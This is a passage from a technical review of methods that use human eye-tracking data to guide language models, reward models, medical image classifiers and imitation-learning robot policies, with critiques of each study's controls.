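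Here uᵢ is the word's predicted share of the reading time. If a text has two words that both score 4, with predicted shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the products of score and share are 3 and 1. The words then get attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.5 each.

The gaze predictor trained first on more than 10 million sentences annotated by E-Z Reader, a program that simulates eye movements according to a psychological theory of reading, and then on about 75,000 recordings of individual people reading a sentence. Sood and colleagues used the predictor in a model that paraphrases questions and in another that shortens sentences by deleting words. In the table, BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a paraphrase shares with a reference paraphrase.

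| Version | Paraphrasing, 50,000 examples (BLEU-4) | Paraphrasing, 100,000 examples (BLEU-4) | Sentence compression (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze predictor | 24.62 | 27.81 | 83.4 |
| Predictor with random starting values | 25.26 | 27.11 | 83.7 |
| Trained predictor, kept fixed | 25.73 | 28.26 | 83.9 |
| Trained predictor, adapted to the task | 26.24 | 28.82 | 85.0 |

The paper's main result is a paraphrasing system that beats the previous best, which scored 17.9 BLEU-4, by more than 10 points. About nine tenths of that gain does not come from gaze, because the version without a gaze predictor already scores 27.81.

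Some of the remaining improvement comes from letting the predictor depart from human gaze. In the best version, the task loss keeps adjusting the predictor, and nothing keeps its output close to real reading times. As the model learned to paraphrase one question, for example, the predictor came to focus on fewer words, especially "travel", which the correct paraphrase replaces with "visit". When Sood and colleagues kept the predictor fixed, so that it still predicted human reading, the gain over a model without gaze shrank from 1.01 to 0.45 points for paraphrasing with 100,000 examples and from 1.6 to 0.5 for compression.

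The version with random starting values has the same number of parameters as the full model but scored 1.0 to 1.7 points lower, so the predictor's earlier training did help. However, that training used a lot of news text as well as gaze data, and random starting values remove the effects of both. A predictor trained on the same text to output word frequencies would have separated the two effects.

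### Predicting gaze as a second task

A model can also learn to predict reading times alongside its main task. Gaze then shapes the internal representations that both tasks share, and affects attention only indirectly. Barrett and colleagues mention that Mishra and colleagues (2018) had earlier used this idea in sentiment analysis.

Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*, tested training on gaze data with RoBERTa, a Transformer from 2019 that had learned from a large amount of text before any training on a specific task. They trained a separate model on the gaze of each of 12 people who had read an entire Agatha Christie novel, then averaged the results. Each model learned to predict five gaze measures for each word, such as the length of the first fixation and the total reading time.

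They combined this with 10 language tasks in several ways. The model could learn to predict gaze first and then the task, or alternate between the two as in Barrett and colleagues' method. In another version, a trained gaze predictor supplied reading times for the task's own sentences, so the model learned both from the same text. The table shows three of the tasks. Its last column gives the average correlation between attention in the model's final layer and people's total reading times.

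| Training | Sentiment of film reviews | Grammatical acceptability | Whether one text implies another | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Gaze, then task | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Alternating | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Predicted gaze on task sentences | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Sentiment classification did not improve, and performance on the other two tasks fell. The average across all 10 tasks was 0.83 without gaze, 0.82 when gaze training came first and 0.81 with alternating training. The only improvements in any of these versions were gains of 0.01 on judging how similar two sentences are. Dini and colleagues present this as good news because attention became more human-like while performance mostly held up, but it is a null result for accuracy.

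The increase in correlation is also a little hard to interpret, because Dini and colleagues ignored the sign of each correlation. A model that gave *less* attention to words people read for longer would still count as similar to people.

### Following the order of fixations

Reading times don't record the order in which people look at words. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of reading datasets, points out that adding gaze to a text model is difficult because eye movements unfold over time while the text stays the same. Readers skip some words and go back to others, so someone reading "The plot was incoherent" might look at "plot", then "incoherent", then "plot" again.

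One group of methods rearranges the model's word vectors into the order in which a reader's eyes fixate on the words. A second module then processes the resulting sequence, such as "plot, incoherent, plot", as if it were a text. Deng and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in "Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision". According to a review by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, fine-tuning trains two modules in parallel, one that receives the fixation sequence and one that doesn't. A program generates the sequences by simulating eye movements, so no one has to record gaze for the task's sentences. The method uses gaze to change the order of the model's internal representations, not as a target for its attention weights, despite the word "supervision" in the title.

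### Do the gains shrink with larger models and datasets?

Gaze data may help less as language models improve. Much of the variation in reading time depends on how rare or unexpected a word is, and a model trained to predict missing words in a large amount of text has already learned a lot about both. Dini and colleagues found that RoBERTa's attention correlated significantly with the reading times of half of their readers before the model was trained on any gaze data.

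Their null result fits this explanation, as does an earlier one from Khurana and colleagues (2023). That model used simulated gaze for several tasks and scored lower on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, than an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, another pretrained Transformer. However, *Gaze-infused BERT* (2024) builds a representation of gaze into the Transformer's attention and reports consistent improvements on 15 datasets.

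Results are also mixed on how the amount of training data affects the gain from gaze. In Barrett and colleagues' study, gaze helped least on grammatical errors, with a gain of 0.44 points. This task had by far the most training sentences, but it also had the highest score without gaze, so there may have been less to gain. When Sood and colleagues doubled the number of paraphrasing examples, the gain over a model without a gaze predictor fell from 1.62 to 1.01 points, but the gain over one whose predictor started from random values rose from 0.98 to 1.71. *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (2023), which builds reading times into recurrent networks, covers only two fairly small datasets and leaves open whether larger ones would give better or worse results.

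*EyeMulator* (2025) provides a more direct comparison, using human gaze to fine-tune six language models to write, translate and summarize computer code. For translation, the largest relative gain was 18.1% with little training data and 10.8% with the full dataset. For code completion, the reported gains reach 34.4%. These figures come from the training recipes that worked best for each model, so the gains may look larger than they would with a recipe chosen in advance.

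Ordinary regularization could again explain the cases where gaze helps more with little data. The effect of model size is harder to judge, because the studies with larger models also changed the method, the task and the kind of gaze data.

### Gaze in preference training

Recent work has used gaze in preference training, which teaches a language model to favour the responses people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to keep the trained model from changing too much.

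Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used DPO to teach grammatical acceptability to Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They had 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the gaze of 38 people who had each read one sentence from every pair. They added a loss for each pair:

gaze loss = cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal vectors for the two sentences, and their cosine is 1 when they point the same way. The vectors g₁ and g₀ contain measures of how people read the sentences, such as the number of fixations and the total reading time. If the cosine is 0.9, the loss is 1.8 for a gaze difference of 2 and 0.45 for a difference of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model's representations apart most strongly for pairs that people read very differently. The loss applies to whole sentences and includes no target for where the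 model should attend.

The table gives the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The "unfamiliar" sentences differ substantially from the training data.

| Training | Familiar kinds of sentence | Unfamiliar kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the cosine term, without gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
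| DPO with gaze from individual readers | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| DPO with gaze averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |

Plain DPO made the model slightly worse, perhaps because there were so few examples. Adding the full gaze loss raised the model's score on unfamiliar sentences by 0.096, and nearly half of that gain came from the cosine term alone, which needs no gaze data.

For the best version, Bondar and colleagues turned each sentence pair into 20 training examples by combining gaze from different readers. Averaging gaze over readers instead lowered the score to 0.455, about the same as without gaze, even though averaging should make gaze a more reliable measure of a sentence's difficulty. The advantage may therefore depend more on the variation among the 20 examples than on the information gaze provides about the sentences. Assigning each pair the gaze differences from another pair would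 test this.

Simulated gaze added little. With 30 extra sentence pairs and simulated fixations, the score rose from 0.436 to 0.446 on unfamiliar sentences and stayed almost the same on familiar ones. The simulator didn't predict how long fixations last, so this version used only counts, such as the number of fixations.

Dini and colleagues used the same collection of acceptability judgements and found that gaze lowered performance. Their readers read a novel, while Bondar and colleagues' readers read the sentences being judged. This difference may have affected the results, although the two studies also used different models and very different amounts of training data.

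### Gaze-based reward models

A reward model gives a numerical score to a chatbot's response, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. With r for the model's score, the loss for a pair is

−log(1 / (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

which falls as the preferred response scores further above the rejected one.

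Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added gaze to a reward model in a method called GazeReward. A separate program predicts reading measures for each word of the prompt and response. A small network converts these measures into vectors, which the reward model receives as extra input, either placed before the text or added to the word vectors.

Unlike attention supervision, GazeReward takes gaze predictions as an input, so its reward model needs them during use as well as in training. It has no alignment loss or any other part of training that rewards attention resembling a reader's.

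The method raised accuracy on held-out pairs, where random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the range of results across different gaze measures and ways of adding them. Each result is an average of three runs. OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are public collections of rated chatbot responses.

| Base model | OASST1, no gaze | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, no gaze | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
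| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

Every variant improved on its baseline, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the baselines were weak, and on HelpSteer2 they were only 3 to 5 points better than guessing. On RewardBench, a broader test, the Mistral model scored 41.2% without gaze, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 59.9% to 60.5% with it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 40%, which is correct in relative terms but is in large part because the baseline was so low. They attribute the weak results to small models and little training data, and suggest testing the method on larger models.

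It is also unclear why predicted gaze should help. The program computes it from the same text that the reward model reads, so it contains no information about what the people who rated the responses looked at. It may present useful properties of the text, such as the difficulty of each word, in a form that a model can learn from quickly. The extra inputs and parameters might also help by themselves. Feeding the model word lengths, word frequencies or random numbers in the same way would distinguish these explanations, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward only with a reward model that had no added input.

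Recorded gaze could supply information that isn't in the text. For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses and chose between them. People read preferred responses differently from rejected ones, and their reading patterns correlated more strongly with language models' attention on the preferred responses. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found that gaze also carries information about how confident people are when choosing between two images. The study suggests giving confident judgements more weight when training a reward model. This would use gaze to judge the quality of a label, without assuming that a model's attention should match people's gaze.

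### The missing comparisons

The table lists the closest control in each of the main experiments.

| Study | What gaze acts on | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Attention weights, as a target | Word frequency as the target |
| Sood and colleagues | Attention weights, as a multiplier | Gaze predictor with random starting values |
| Dini and colleagues | Shared internal representations | Training on the task alone |
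| Bondar and colleagues | Sentence representations | The same loss without the gaze difference |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (GazeReward) | Input | The same reward model without gaze |

Only Barrett and colleagues compared gaze with word frequency, and none of these experiments used word length or shuffled gaze as a control. Length also affects reading time, and in Bondar and colleagues' experiment a longer sentence will usually receive more fixations whether or not it is grammatical. Rare words tend to be longer, so the frequency control partly covers word length, but a target that combined both would be a stricter test of gaze.

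If researchers shuffled reading times across all words, "the" would often receive a long duration and "incoherent" a short one. Real gaze could outperform the shuffled times merely because it reflects word length and frequency. A better control would exchange durations only between words of similar length and frequency. This would preserve all the information a word list can provide and remove what is specific to the sentence, such as a reader slowing down at a word that contradicts the previous clause.

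## Does gaze keep image classifiers from relying on shortcuts?

Researchers often present gaze as a remedy for shortcuts in image classification, sometimes in their papers' titles, but most of their experiments measure only in-distribution accuracy, which can't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. The experiments show gains in accuracy, mostly on small medical datasets.

### Why radiology is the main testing ground

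Labelled scans are scarce because only specialists can label them, but those specialists already look closely at every scan as part of their job. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker under the screen to record where two radiologists looked as they graded knee X-rays. Recording gaze took 31% to 60% less time than having the radiologists draw boxes around abnormal areas, depending on the severity of the disease.

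Scans also contain many potential shortcuts, such as the metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia study, or a chest tube, which is often there because doctors have already found the disease. The disease itself can be hard to spot. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* that a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, may cover only 1.36% of an X-ray.

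### What would show that a model avoided a shortcut

Suppose that 90% of the sick patients in a dataset come from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones from hospital B. A classifier that recognizes only the hospital is right 90% of the time on a random split, but only 10% of the time on a test set with the proportions reversed.

A convincing experiment needs a shortcut that the researchers know about or have planted, and test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. To show that the gaze data caused any improvement, it also needs control maps, such as random scores, a fixed central blob or the gaze recorded for another patient. The central blob is especially important for chest X-rays. In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays, and their gaze rested longest on the middle of the image, where the heart and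 lungs are.

Most studies instead show heat maps in which the gaze-trained model highlights the diseased area, but a model can highlight that area and still rely on a shortcut. For example, if hospital A's scanner produces higher-contrast images, a classifier can recognize the hospital from the lungs themselves, and its heat map will highlight the lungs.

### Using gaze to mask the input

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, radiologists' gaze determines which patches the model receives. The method, called EG-ViT, has five steps:

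1. Software extracts the fixations from a radiologist's gaze and turns them into a heat map.
2. It scales the image to 14 × 14 patches and shrinks the heat map to the same grid.
3. A mask keeps the 49 patches with the highest gaze values and blanks out the other 147.
4. The masked image passes through every layer except the last.
5. Before the last layer, the model adds back the original vectors of all 196 patches, to preserve the context.

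The fifth step weakens the protection against shortcuts because it lets a hospital marker in the corner affect the last layer, though not the earlier ones. One layer may be too little to recognize a complicated pattern, but it could be enough to recognize a bright marker.

Ma and colleagues don't say outright whether the mask also applies at test time. Wu and colleagues describe EG-ViT as using gaze only in training. If so, the early layers first receive the whole image at test time, without having been trained to ignore a marker. If the mask did apply at test time, a radiologist would have to look at every new scan, and the choice of patches would give the model some of the radiologist's judgement.

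Ma and colleagues tested EG-ViT on 410 mammograms, viewed by one radiologist, and 1,170 chest X-rays, viewed by three. Each mammogram shows no mass, a benign mass or a malignant mass, and 268 of the chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. They split each dataset at random and used 80% for training. The table's AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. ResNet is an older type of image classifier, and ViT-S is a vision transformer of the same size as EG-ViT.

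| Model | Mammograms, accuracy | Chest X-rays, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.57% | 69.17% | 0.69 |
| ViT-S | 83.13% | 81.20% | 0.74 |
| ViT-B (four times larger) | 87.95% | 86.00% | 0.87 |
| EG-ViT | 92.77% | 85.60% | 0.74 |

On mammograms, EG-ViT was 9.6 points more accurate than ViT-S, which is only eight more correct answers on a test set of about 83 images. ResNet-50, without gaze, got just one fewer right than EG-ViT. On chest X-rays, EG-ViT was more accurate than ViT-S but no better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.

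ResNet-50's accuracy on the chest X-rays is suspiciously low, since always answering "no pneumothorax" would score about 77%. Wu and colleagues later measured 84.0% for ResNet-50 on the same collection, which leaves EG-ViT only 1.6 points ahead.

The evidence on shortcuts comes from heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. Ma and colleagues compared the two models' heat maps by eye for all 410 mammograms, most of which they had used for training. They judged EG-ViT's map significantly better for 264. In 151 of these, it corrected the location, for example by moving from the edge of the background to the breast tissue. In the other 113, it emphasized the right area more strongly.

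The background may have been a shortcut because of how Ma and colleagues cropped the mammograms. They cropped images with a mass so that each crop contained the mass, but cropped normal images at random places, which could include more empty background. Background would then help to predict "normal" in both the training and the test set. Changing the background and checking whether the classifier's prediction changed would have tested this directly.

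They compared gaze with other masks. Masks made from the model's own Grad-CAM maps reached at most 83.13% accuracy on mammograms and 82.40% on chest X-rays, well below the gaze mask's accuracy. But a mask that kept a 7 × 7 block around the most-viewed patch lowered mammogram accuracy to 79.52%, so the benefit depends on how gaze is converted into a mask. They didn't test random masks or a fixed central block. The central block would have been especially informative for mammograms, because every mass in the test set was in the centre of its crop.

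### Supervising the heat map instead

Masking controls which information enters the model, whereas an alignment loss leaves the image intact and changes how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues applied an alignment loss to class activation maps. Near its end, their classifier has a set of features fₖ at every position of a 16 × 16 grid, and each class c has a weight wₖ for each feature. The map for that class is

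A(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(x, y)

Unlike attention weights, this map averages exactly to the class score. But it doesn't show where in the image the information came from, because the features at each position draw on a wide area. For example, a marker in the corner can affect the value at the knee joint.

With G for the gaze map, the loss is

alignment loss = mean of (A − G)² / 2σ² + log σ

Training also adjusts σ, which sets the weight given to differences between the model's attention and human gaze. For a mean squared difference of 0.04, the best σ is 0.2 and the difference is multiplied by 12.5. For a difference of 0.25, the best σ is 0.5 and the multiplier is only 2. Giving larger differences less weight reduces the influence of noisy gaze, but it would also reduce the influence of accurate gaze if the model persistently relied on the wrong region.

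Wang and colleagues graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4, using 1,000 test images from patients not in the training set. Adding 100 gaze maps, which are needed only in training, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.3% to 54.2% with 400 training images, and from 61.6% to 64.9% with 1,000.

More gaze data didn't help further. With 1,000 training images, 200 gaze maps gave 61.7%, almost the same as using no gaze maps, while 200 hand-drawn boxes gave 63.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that gaze narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy, but ordinary regularization can do that too. They didn't compare gaze maps with random or central maps, identify a shortcut, or test on images from a different source.

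### Predicting gaze for new scans

Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a radiologist at test time by training a network to predict the gaze map from the scan. A second network then treats parts of the image as nodes in a graph, and each node exchanges information with its nearest neighbours. The distance from node i to node j depends on their features x and their predicted gaze g:

distance = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 3 × (gᵢ − gⱼ)² × gᵢ

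Suppose a node on the lung has a gaze value of 0.9. A second lung node has a gaze value of 0.8 and a squared feature distance of 0.5 from the first, and a background node has a gaze value of 0.1 and a squared feature distance of 0.3 from the first. The background node is closer by features alone, but adding gaze raises its distance to 2.03 and the second lung node's to only 0.53, so the two lung nodes connect. The method changes which parts of the image exchange information but doesn't remove any of them.

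Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.2% on the pneumothorax data and from 75.7% to 85.1% on another chest X-ray dataset with three diagnoses. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 250 and 107 images, so each gain would be about 10 more images classified correctly. An earlier network that receives a radiologist's real gaze at test time scored 85.6% and 83.2%.

The predicted map adds no information to the scan, so it may help by biasing the model toward a useful way of processing the scan, such as relating parts of the chest to one another. A generator trained on the average gaze map could show whether the model needs anything more specific than average gaze. Wu and colleagues compared different generator designs, but they trained all of them on real gaze. Their evidence on shortcuts is again a set of heat maps. In some of them, networks that use real gaze also highlight areas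 unrelated to the disease.

### Vision-language models for chest X-rays

Newer studies use gaze to train models that connect scans with text. Some radiologists describe what they see while an eye tracker records them, so researchers can match each sentence to the region the radiologist was looking at. *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) converts that region into a yes-or-no label for each image patch. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gradual fall in gaze around each fixation and uses gaze only in pretraining. Both methods beat earlier systems, but Liu and colleagues also added patients' histories and disease labels, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaze.

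*Eyes on the Image* (Riju, Joy and Anwar, 2025) also reports better diagnoses from a classifier that combines the scan with radiologists' fixations, transcripts and boxes around abnormal regions.

Lee and colleagues built GazeX from Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained it to learn both where radiologists look on a scan and in what order. Its predicted gaze positions correlated with those of radiologists at about 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.44 for a version of Qwen2-VL trained on boxes made from the same kind of gaze data. Removing any of the three gaze-related parts of the training made its diagnoses less accurate.

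GazeX also outperformed other systems on a collection of X-rays that it had not trained on. This is a better test than a random split because a shortcut specific to the training hospital should stop working. But the other systems differed from GazeX in much more than gaze, and Lee and colleagues compared GazeX with and without its gaze-related parts only on the original collection. It is therefore unclear whether gaze helped GazeX transfer to new hospitals.

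### Photographs of birds and everyday objects

Gaze could help tell similar bird species apart, because they may differ only in a small patch of colour. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed people two similar species, then asked which of the two appeared in a photo. Five people viewed each of 11,788 photos. In 84.4% of photos, viewers looked longest at the body part that best distinguished the two species.

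Rong and colleagues used this gaze in two ways. First, they added nine crops from the most-viewed parts of each training photo to the training set, so the classifier needs no gaze at test time. Second, in both training and testing, they gave the classifier each photo along with a copy brightened where people had looked. They also tried both methods with maps computed from a trained classifier instead of gaze.

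| Source of the maps | Extra training crops | Second copy of the photo |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 85.58% | 85.58% |
| Grad-CAM | 87.68% | 85.04% |
| Integrated gradients | 87.73% | 85.66% |
| Human gaze | 88.00% | 86.99% |

Nearly nine tenths of the gain from the crops didn't require human gaze. Gaze had a clearer advantage as an extra input, but the classifier then receives help from someone who has just examined the test photo. People looked for the feature that separated a particular pair of species, so where they looked may also reveal which pair it was.

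*Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) has the same problem. Li, Xue and Su recorded 20 people looking at enlarged versions of 60,000 small photos of ten kinds of object, and gave the classifier each gaze path along with the photo. Accuracy rose from 81.18% to 84.20% for a vision transformer and from 70.97% to 81.78% for ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues motivate the method with a classifier that had learned to associate people with buses and horses. They split the photos at random and didn't build a test set in which that association fails. Their evidence that gaze corrected the shortcut is a set of attention maps for photos that the original model got wrong.

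The gain could also come from the gaze path revealing the label, since people may scan a horse differently from a truck. Replacing each path with one recorded for another photo of the same kind of object would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the classifier would be using the path to recognize the object rather than to find the right region.

The next table compares the main studies against the criteria for showing that a model avoided a shortcut.

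| Study | Role of gaze | Gaze at test time | Test set that removes a known shortcut | Closest control for the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (EG-ViT) | Masks patches | Apparently none | No | Grad-CAM masks |
| Wang and colleagues | Target for the heat map | None | No | Hand-drawn boxes |
| Wu and colleagues | Changes graph connections | Predicted | No | None |
| Rong and colleagues (crops) | Selects extra training images | None | No | Maps from a classifier |
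| Li and colleagues | Extra input | Recorded | No | None |

### An experiment with planted shortcuts

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran the missing kind of test, using masks of the relevant regions instead of gaze. Their first task was to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. In training, the bottom corner containing a small box revealed the answer, and in the test the corners were swapped. An ordinary classifier relied on the box and had a test AUC of 0. Methods that used the masks prevented this, and most also produced heat maps that no longer highlighted the box.

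They then planted shortcuts in real X-rays. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one collection and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. A model that recognized only the source would have an AUC of 0.10. The mask excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differed. The other task was detecting pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. For this task, the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

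They compared several ways to use the masks, all of them only in training:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff gives the model both the full and the shuffled image and penalizes differences between its internal representations of them.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
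- Right for the Right Reasons is the gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues.

The table gives the AUC on the reversed test sets, followed by the overlap between the mask and the model's heat map, where 1 is a perfect match. Each value is an average over 10 runs.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC / overlap | Pneumonia, AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
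| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the heat map. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the largest gain in AUC, but its heat map overlapped less with the expert boxes than the ordinary model's did. GradMask had one of the highest overlaps, but it classified images no better than chance. The choice of heat map doesn't explain ActDiff's lower overlap, because the overlap also fell when Viviano and colleagues made the heat map from plain gradients or by hiding parts of the image and measuring the change in output.

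A model may learn a feature inside the mask and then respond to similar features outside it. The mask also can't exclude a shortcut that lies within the relevant region. The direction of the X-ray, for example, changes the appearance of the whole chest. In the experiment with crosses, the shortcut had a definite location, which may be why the heat maps were a good guide.

The gains also call for caution. In a later search over a wider range of settings, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 on pneumonia with its penalty multiplied by about 10⁻¹². Viviano and colleagues suspect that the small boxes give even a tiny penalty a large effect. A simpler explanation is that such a penalty has almost no effect and the gain came from something else, such as a much lower learning rate than the ordinary model's. They didn't try random masks, which could have helped distinguish these explanations. They also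 acknowledge that their samples were small and their shifts large, so the weak link between heat maps and robustness may not hold in other settings.

The masks hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On ordinary pneumonia data, the AUC was 0.76 with ordinary training, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with masked training. Developers who tune a method on such data will therefore tend to choose a weak penalty or none. In another test, Viviano and colleagues gave the validation set the same shortcut as the training set. They fixed the weight of each penalty at 1, because validation accuracy could no longer be used to choose the best one. ActDiff's AUC on the reversed pneumonia test was 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 of an ordinary model. They recommend choosing the weight on validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, even if nobody knows exactly which shortcuts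 differ there.

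## Does gaze supervision help models that interpret video or control robots?

A robot's mistake, unlike a scan classifier's, changes its next input, so a shortcut that barely lowers accuracy on recorded data can make the robot fail completely. Gaze is also easier to justify as a training signal for robots than in the experiments with newspaper readers, because the person whose actions the robot copies was looking at the scene in order to act in it.

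### The brake light on the dashboard

Many robots learn by imitation. A person performs a task, often by operating the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. The usual training method, behaviour cloning, treats the recording as a set of labelled examples, with an observation o as the input and the person's action as the label. Training reduces the average error of the predicted action π(o), and the resulting model is called a policy.

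Behaviour cloning can lead to causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the person's actions but doesn't cause them. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by the work of de Haan and colleagues. A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the car brakes. The driver brakes because a traffic light is red, but a camera inside the car records both lights, so the policy could learn to rely on the dashboard light instead.

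Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds during a one-minute drive. The dashboard light comes on one picture after the driver starts braking and goes off one picture after the driver stops. A policy that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on chooses the right action for 598 of the 600 pictures, or 99.7%. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

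### How GABRIL uses gaze

Drivers look at traffic lights much more than at brake indicators. GABRIL, the method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses this difference by adding an alignment loss to behaviour cloning. Its human importance map for frame i combines gaze from k frames before to k frames after:

map = Σ α^|j| × N(gaze at frame i + j, width γ / β^|j|), for j from −k to k

N is a smooth bump centred on the gaze point. Both α and β are below 1, so gaze from more distant frames adds a fainter and slightly wider bump. For video games, α = 0.7, so gaze three frames away has about a third of the weight of current gaze. Past gaze represents objects that people remember after looking away. Future gaze helps because people often look at an object shortly before they need it, and training can use it because the recording is already complete. A long fixation adds many bumps in one place,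 while a quick eye movement adds little anywhere.

GABRIL compares this map with the activity of the policy's image encoder, the layers that process the picture before other layers choose an action. At each position in the encoder's last layer, it averages the absolute values of all the features. It then applies softmax across the positions and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The alignment loss is the mean squared difference between the two maps. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

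The loss can make the features around the dashboard light small, but they can still influence the action if the layers that choose it multiply them by large weights. This resembles the loophole in visual question answering, where a model's attention could move to the bananas without its answer depending on them.

### A proof that gaze makes policies robust

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for gaze. They divide everything in a scene into causal factors s, which a good policy needs to know, and confounders t, which may accompany the right action but don't determine it. A policy is robust if changing only the confounders never changes how it acts:

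P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

The word "do" means that someone sets these factors deliberately, for example by disconnecting the dashboard light. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Gaze ignores confounders, so people's gaze maps have the same distribution whatever t is.
- The encoder's features determine the gaze map, and the gaze map determines the features. In mathematical terms, the function from features to gaze is invertible.

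The gaze map determines the features from which the policy chooses its action, so the action depends only on the gaze map. Since confounders don't affect the gaze map, they don't affect the action either.

The logic is valid, but invertibility rules out most useful policies. A driver approaching a junction looks at the traffic light whether it is red or green. If the gaze map is the same in both cases, a policy that depends only on the gaze map wouldn't be misled by the dashboard light, but it couldn't drive because it would have to do the same thing at a red light as at a green one.

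Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that neither assumption fully holds in practice, because experts are sometimes distracted by confounders and a working encoder has to contain more information than gaze does. They also point out that a policy that always takes the same action meets their definition of robustness. Their method therefore drops invertibility, which removes the guarantee. Once the features contain something that the gaze map lacks, such as the colour of the traffic light, the proof no longer rules out that they contain the dashboard light too.

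### Results on games and simulated driving

The experiments are better evidence. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They tested each method on the ordinary games and on "confounded" versions, which also show the previous action on screen, much as the dashboard light does. The table shows how much each method improved on behaviour cloning's score, averaged over the games, with eight training runs per game.

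| Method | Uses gaze | Ordinary games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD | Yes, also during play | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GMD with GABRIL | Yes, also during play | 22.7% | 32.7% |

OREO hides randomly chosen objects during training, and GMD switches off features at random, using gaze to influence which ones. On the ordinary games, OREO matched GABRIL without any gaze data, so a gain of that size doesn't require gaze. On the confounded games, GABRIL's gain was more than twice as large as OREO's, which suggests gaze helped against the shortcut in particular.

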